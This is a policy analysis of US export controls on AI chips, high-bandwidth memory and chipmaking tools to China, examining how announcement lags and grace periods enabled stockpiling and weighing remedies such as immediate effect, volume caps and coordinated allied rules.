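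How long the gap in HBM supply lasts will depend largely on CXMT's progress. If CXMT is starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, as Wang and colleagues expected, with the same yield of about 25%, Huawei would get enough memory for nearly 80,000 950DTs a month from about May 2027. That is more than the roughly 62,000 HBM-based Ascends a month it averaged in 2026, so if the stockpile runs out in December, the gap would last about five months. If CXMT reaches that level a year late, the gap would last 17 months. The reports from October and November 2026 of low yields and "limited production" make a delay likely.

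The pessimistic view is that the stockpile hid how little HBM China could make. A large part of the dies and nearly all the HBM in Huawei's 800,000 Ascends in 2025 were foreign, although the chips looked like the output of a domestic industry. Epoch AI expects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, will produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. That is not much more than the 880,000 Epoch estimates for 2026 with HBM from all sources, and about 1% of what it expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. The stockpile may also have made the shortage worse by letting CXMT delay its switch to HBM, though CXMT might have waited anyway because ordinary memory was so profitable.

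Both views fit the evidence up to the end of 2026 and differ mainly about 2027. Huawei's phone business ran out of stockpiled chips about a year before it had a domestic replacement, and it lost most of its sales. Its AI business is better placed because it can sell the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM, and its Chinese customers have few alternatives.

China also has a reserve that Huawei's phone business lacked. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as the Ascends Huawei was expected to make in 2026. If Beijing let them in and Nvidia's licences still allowed the sales, the chips could cover much of a shortage in 2027, but they would displace sales of domestic chips, which Beijing has been trying to protect.

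## Announcement lags and grace periods as a policy choice

Chinese companies built up most of these stocks between the first rumour of a control and the day it became binding. The US government controls the length of at least part of that period. Critics therefore see the delay as a flaw in the controls, while many of the companies that must comply want a longer one.

### Which interval let more through

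The table gives the announcement lag and the grace period for seven controls. The last two columns include purchases that buyers would have made anyway.

| Item | First credible warning | Announced | Binding from | Lag (days) | Grace (days) | Delivered in the lag | Delivered in the grace period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made to Huawei's designs | February 2020 | 15 May 2020 | 14 September 2020 | About 90 | 122 | Unknown | Unknown |
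| A800 and H800 | Late June 2023 | 17 October 2023 | 23 October 2023 | About 112 | 6 | $3.3–4.1 billion | About $0.2 billion |
| HBM | About March 2024 | 2 December 2024 | 31 December 2024 | About 270 | 29 | 4.4–9.2 million stacks | 2.2–7 million stacks |
| H20 | Late January 2025 | 9 April 2025, by letter | 9 April 2025 | About 70 | 0 | $4.6 billion | None |
| NXT:2000i and newer scanners | July 2022 | 30 June 2023 | 1 January 2024, counting licences | About 360 | 185 | About €2.8 billion | About €4.6 billion |
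| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i scanners | 17 October 2023 | 6 September 2024 | 7 September 2024 | 325 | 1 | About €8 billion | One day's deliveries |
| Overseas computing | January 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 19 November 2026, later for existing services | About 300 | 3 | Unknown | Unknown |

The A800 and scanner figures assume an even pace of sales within each reporting period. The A800 figures are upper limits because Nvidia's accounts combine China with other restricted countries. The scanner figures cover everything ASML sold to China, including machines the rules did not restrict. The HBM figures are ranges because Samsung may have shipped its last 7 million stacks in December or spread them over the whole quarter.

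Nearly all the stockpiled Nvidia chips arrived during the announcement lag. The A800 and H800 had a grace period of six days, and the H20 had none, so all the rush buying of H20s came before the letter restricting them. Abolishing grace periods would have kept very few of these chips out of China.

HBM is the main exception, if Patel and colleagues are right about the timing. By their figures, China received 7 million of its 13 million stacks (54%) in the last month, or about 240,000 a day, compared with at most 16,000 a day over the previous nine months. But if Samsung shipped those 7 million evenly from October to December, about four-fifths of the stacks it sold to China left before the announcement.

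ASML also sold more machines in the grace period than in the lag, partly because the Dutch government licensed some shipments until the end of 2023 and partly because ASML was clearing old orders. The one-day grace period for older scanners made little difference. The Dutch government kept granting licences, and Chinese companies received almost as many NXT:1980i scanners in 2025 as in 2024.

### Why the delays exist

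An export control takes months to write. BIS began developing its October 2022 rule that spring, using information the National Security Council had given it in January, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. After BIS wrote the draft, the White House budget office asked six other departments to review it. BIS also consulted a technical committee that includes industry representatives. By the time a rule is ready, many people know about it, and any of them can leak it.

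Officials sometimes warn of coming restrictions themselves. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. BIS later described his remarks as a preview of the October rule.

Allied governments add further delay. The European Commission has sought the power to control exports of key technologies itself, but all 27 member states would have to agree, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. Japan and the Netherlands won exemptions from the American tool controls of December 2024, and in return they were expected to announce their own rules within "days and weeks", according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). The Dutch measures took effect four months later.

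Lobbying can lengthen the process or weaken the result. AI Frontiers attributes CXMT's absence from the Entity List to extensive Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which gets 45% of its revenue from China. U.S. officials are also receptive to American companies, since CSIS identifies limiting those companies' losses as one of the three aims of the controls.

Drafting, diplomacy and lobbying all lengthen the announcement lag. Grace periods exist mainly because some goods are already in transit or half-made, and because companies need time to understand a rule.

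GAO analysed 145 public comments on the 2022 and 2023 rules and interviewed companies, industry associations and a lawyer. It heard that two engineers could read the same part of a rule in completely different ways, and that some companies had stopped exporting until they understood what was still legal. The deadline for the October 2023 chip rule was also unclear, because a press release from BIS (2023) gave 16 November and the published rule gave 17 November.

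The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have made the HBM controls in its December 2024 rule binding at once and kept the 29-day delay for the more complicated tool controls. BIS acknowledged that month that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls", but the HBM controls were simple for the companies they mainly affected. Three companies made almost all the world's HBM, and every stack they made was over the limit. BIS expected only about ten notifications a year under the HBM exception.

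### What the law requires

US law requires almost none of this delay, because export controls are exempt from the usual rulemaking procedure, including the wait of at least 30 days before a final rule takes effect. The exemption, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), also covers the usual provisions for judicial review, so an exporter who sues over the lack of notice has little chance of overturning a control.

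BIS also argued in the December 2024 rule that the controls would be exempt anyway because they involve a military or foreign affairs function.

The one remaining notice duty requires the president to tell two congressional committees in advance about any proposed change to the export regulations and to explain the reasons. The law sets no minimum period, so a few hours might be enough.

A technology policy researcher told a House panel in April 2025 that the executive branch has "really good authorities" over chip exports but should use them better, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025). BIS officials told GAO that they had issued the 2022 and 2023 rules without waiting for public comment partly to avoid stockpiling. Even so, BIS gave companies about 30 days to comply with most of the 2023 rule and with the HBM controls.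 It may have kept the delay that applies to ordinary rules.

The 90-day grace period in the November 2026 rule on overseas computing is easier to explain, because an executive order gives BIS up to 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the president. A data centre that applied on the first day should therefore have an answer before it has to stop serving its Chinese customers.

### Do warnings cause excess purchases?

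The argument that these delays are a design flaw depends on three claims: warnings cause excess purchases, the purchases weaken the control, and the government could have acted faster.

The evidence for the first claim is strongest for HBM, because Chinese companies seem to have bought far more than their chips could use. For the H20, fear of a ban seems to have increased orders much more than deliveries.

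Defenders of the existing process can reply that demand was rising anyway. This is a good answer in the case of the A800, the H800 and most of the scanners ASML sold in 2023 and 2024, but not in the case of HBM.

Keeping a particular rule secret would not have prevented all the excess purchases, because Huawei in 2019, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2024, began preparing before any leak about the rule that later affected them.

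Less warning might also lead companies to hold a permanent reserve, as gas traders do in Chaton and colleagues' model when they expect very late warnings. Shorter notice would then reduce last-minute rushes but increase stocks at other times.

### How much do the stocks weaken a control?

A stockpile delays the effect of a control. Wang predicted in December 2024 that China's chip industry would feel the new restrictions only in late 2025 or 2026, because many companies had spent the previous year buying extra equipment. The sharp rise in Chinese AI chip prices in 2026 fits that prediction, though ordinary memory also became scarce worldwide.

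The effect of the HBM grace period can be estimated from Epoch AI's assumptions that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and that 80% of its packaged chips worked. At eight stacks per chip, 7 million stacks would be enough for 560,000 working Ascend 910Cs, more than a third of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If only 2.2 million stacks left during the grace period, they would be enough for about 176,000.

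Both numbers probably overstate what an immediate ban would have prevented. Samsung and its customers had followed the same leaks for months. If they had expected the rule to apply on the day of its release, they would have tried to ship more of the memory in November.

The usual reply is that a few extra months of chip sales give the buyer an advantage that fades quickly, because the world's AI computing power is growing so fast.

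Lithography scanners stay useful for much longer than chips, so delaying a control on tools by several months can do more lasting damage than delaying a control on chips by the same amount, even though rushes to buy chips attract more attention.

How much ageing matters also depends on how soon the control has to work. If the next two or three years will decide which country leads in AI, ageing offers little reassurance, because a two-year stock covers most of that period. It offers more if the aim is to keep China's chip industry behind over a decade.

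The United States also benefits from a rush. Nvidia and American toolmakers earn money they can spend on research, and Bahel found that a large stockpile may reduce the buyer's incentive to develop a replacement.

### Could the government have acted faster?

The United States could restrict AI chips without delay, because Nvidia is an American company and stopping its exports doesn't require any ally's consent. Officials did this by letter in August 2022, October 2023 and April 2025. The customers Nvidia loses in China go mainly to Huawei and other Chinese designers, which may be a reason not to impose a ban at all but doesn't justify delaying one.

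The diplomatic argument is weaker for HBM than its mostly South Korean supply might suggest, because BIS claimed authority over Korean memory through its foreign direct product rules. No American company stood to lose sales to a rival, since Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023. The long negotiations appear to have been mainly about chipmaking tools, which BIS covered in the same rule. BIS could probably have restricted HBM separately in August 2024, when officials first planned to announce the controls. Doing so would have caused friction with South Korea, whose help Patel and colleagues consider critical for enforcement.

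Controls on chipmaking tools are the difficult case. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, argues that new controls need to be "plurilateral", meaning other producing countries impose them too, to be effective and not counterproductive. A November 2024 think-tank report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) describes how foreign toolmakers used American controls to win business in China. It recommends fewer unilateral controls on tools and more incentives for allies to join. Two companies told GAO that poor international coordination caused more trouble for toolmakers than for chip designers.

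Suppose, for illustration, that China buys 100 machines a month, 40 from American companies and 60 from Dutch and Japanese ones, and that an agreement with allies takes ten months. If Washington waits for the agreement, China gets 1,000 machines in that time. If Washington acts alone and allied companies replace half of the missing American machines, China gets 800. American companies lose 400 sales, and their rivals gain 200.

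Acting first therefore still keeps some machines out of China, but at a high cost to American companies. It works best for machines that only American companies make. It achieves nothing for immersion scanners, which no American company makes, unless the United States extends its rules to foreign sellers.

China can also retaliate. Patel and colleagues report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to let Nvidia resume H20 sales in 2025 to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The ban had lasted only about three months. Its sudden start prevented a final rush to buy, but this mattered little once the government agreed to allow sales again.

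### Immediate effect

The simplest remedy is to make controls take effect on the day they are announced. In February 2026, AI Frontiers proposed introducing future controls with "minimal advance notice" and prioritizing speed over complete allied approval.

There are good precedents for short lags. Some of the October 2022 controls on chipmaking took effect the day BIS released them, according to the law firm WSGR. The November 2026 rule on overseas computing took effect three days after its release.

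Industry groups, by contrast, want BIS to propose rules before issuing them. A letter published by the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC, 2025) objected that BIS had issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 without first proposing it or consulting industry. Some of the companies that GAO interviewed also wanted BIS to return to proposing rules first.

The trade council's letter is also evidence that a lack of formal notice does not keep a rule secret. The associations had learned of the planned rule the month before, and they knew that BIS was about to issue another with stricter controls on HBM.

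In December 2023 a chip industry official, Thornton, said companies needed "significantly more detail as to the medium- and long-term control plan", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Uncertainty Is at All Time High, Chip Industry Official Says* (2023). The request is reasonable for companies that plan factories years ahead, but Chinese buyers would also learn from the plan what to stockpile.

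Another advantage of immediate effect is that it gives opponents less time to get a rule cancelled before companies must comply. The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies 120 days to comply, and two days before the deadline the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

The main drawback is confusion, because some companies will stop lawful exports while their lawyers read the rule, and others will break it by accident. BIS could reduce both problems by promising not to penalise honest mistakes in the first month, as long as the company had not shipped the products the rule mainly targets.

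### Letters to individual sellers

"Is informed" letters can stop the most important sales without shortening the grace period for other companies. The government's notice to Nvidia in October 2023, reported by Export Compliance Daily, had this effect because other companies still had their 30 days.

BIS can also write to foreign companies. In November 2024 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. BIS could probably have sent similar letters to Samsung and SK Hynix on 2 December 2024, once its rule had brought their memory under US export law. Sending them earlier would have been harder, because a letter can impose a licence requirement only on goods that the law already covers.

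A letter binds only the company that receives it, so this remedy suits products with one or a few makers and would be much less useful against hundreds of distributors. Letters are also less open than published rules, and competitors may not know whether they face the same restriction. A letter can cost its recipient a lot, as Nvidia's H20 write-down showed.

### A temporary freeze during talks

Letters and rules that take effect immediately don't shorten the announcement lag, which was longer than the grace period for every control in the table except the 2020 one on Huawei. BIS could shorten the lag with a temporary freeze, stopping sales for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, as soon as it opened talks with allies. The freeze would then either become a permanent control or lapse.

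The H20 letter worked a little like this, because the government waited five days before telling Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. AI Frontiers similarly advises acting before allies have fully agreed. But a longer freeze would be a much bigger step, because American companies would lose sales even if the talks failed and no control followed. Foreign companies outside US jurisdiction could take those sales in the meantime.

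In November 2025, BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule, which was already in effect, for a year as part of trade negotiations with China. The rule extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries majority-owned by listed companies. A government that suspends existing controls to help negotiations is unlikely to impose new ones for the same purpose.

A freeze would also show every buyer exactly which product was at risk. If the talks failed, Chinese companies would have good reason to buy as much as they could on the day the freeze ended.

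### Volume limits

A limit on quantities would let ordinary trade continue but prevent a rush. BIS could, for example, cap each seller's quarterly shipments to China at their average for the previous year.

This would have worked well for HBM. Even a limit set at a generous estimate of China's ordinary needs would have stopped more than half of the 7 million stacks that Samsung reportedly delivered around the deadline. It would have had less effect on H20 shipments, because Nvidia's deliveries before the letter were not far above their 2024 pace.

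BIS accepted the principle in its H200 rule, but Nvidia could use the whole allowance at once. A quarterly limit would prevent this.

The base is hard to set. Buyers who expect a limit have reason to buy more beforehand, which raises the average, and a new product such as the H20 has no long sales record. BIS would also need prompt sales figures from every seller, including foreign ones, and its enforcement staff are already stretched, according to AI Frontiers.

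### Narrower savings clauses

The savings clauses have varied widely. In May 2020, BIS exempted Huawei chips that were already in production, but in October 2022 it exempted only goods in transit on the day of the announcement. The HBM rule exempted goods that were in transit five weeks after the announcement and gave them another four weeks to arrive.

BIS could return to the 2022 approach with little downside. Manufacturers normally send chips and memory by air, so they need days rather than a month to complete a delivery. A scanner ships in many crates and takes longer. BIS could set a separate grace period for each kind of product.

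A clause covering only goods in transit hurts manufacturers with half-finished goods. In 2020 the losses would have been large, because TSMC could not sell chips of Huawei's design to anyone else. They would have been smaller for standard memory, although Samsung might have struggled to find other customers for its older HBM2E. Such a clause would therefore work better for standard products than for custom ones. It would have done little to limit HBM stockpiling unless BIS also removed the 29-day grace period.

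### Simultaneous allied rules

If the United States, the Netherlands and Japan imposed the same control on the same day, the allied lag would disappear. Patel and colleagues called in September 2025 for closer coordination on timing, because matching rules often come six months late or never. They write that Chinese companies order years' worth of equipment during the gap, and that Japanese toolmakers earn extra for rushing deliveries. They also supported the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which suggested aligning controls among allies.

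The sponsors of the MATCH Act want to force such alignment with a deadline, but the Dutch government objects to the United States setting Dutch export policy.

Governments can coordinate export controls quickly when they agree. The United States, the European Union and Japan all restricted technology exports to Russia within weeks of its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But Russia was a small market for chipmaking tools, whereas China accounted for 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024.

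Coordinating rules with allies so they start together can also lengthen the announcement lag. If the United States had delayed its October 2022 tool controls until the Dutch ones were ready, American companies could have kept selling tools to China's advanced factories for most of a year. Waiting would have protected those companies from losing business to rivals in allied countries, but China would have received more equipment.

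The scope of the rules matters as well as their date. According to Patel and colleagues, the Dutch and Japanese controls do not cover re-exports, so a restricted machine could reach China through a third country.

### Thresholds that change automatically

A rule could also specify in advance how its limits will change. BIS would then not need new drafting and talks for each change, and there would be no new decision to leak.

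Buyers could use the timetable to stockpile before each cut. Suppose the H200 rule's limit on the processing score, 21,000, fell by 20% a year. It would be 16,800 after one year and 13,440 after two. The H200 scores about 15,800, so Chinese companies would know two years ahead the day they would lose access to it. American importers reacted strongly to dated tariff cuts under the North American Free Trade Agreement, and Chinese chip buyers would probably react strongly too. Small steps would limit each rush to the few products near the threshold but would not prevent it.

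The two main proposals for adjusting export limits over time would mostly loosen them. Patel and colleagues think the United States should sell China better chips only once Chinese companies can mass-produce a chip competitive with an improved H20. AI Frontiers proposes that BIS regularly audit China's capabilities and set its limits by what China can mass-produce. The United States did something similar in the 1990s, when it repeatedly raised the performance level at which computers needed a licence because ordinary machines kept passing it.

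A threshold tied to Chinese production would give buyers no fixed deadline for stockpiling, but it would depend on estimates too uncertain to use automatically. Forecasts of China's HBM output for 2026 differed more than threefold, and both Nvidia and Huawei would have an interest in influencing the official figure.
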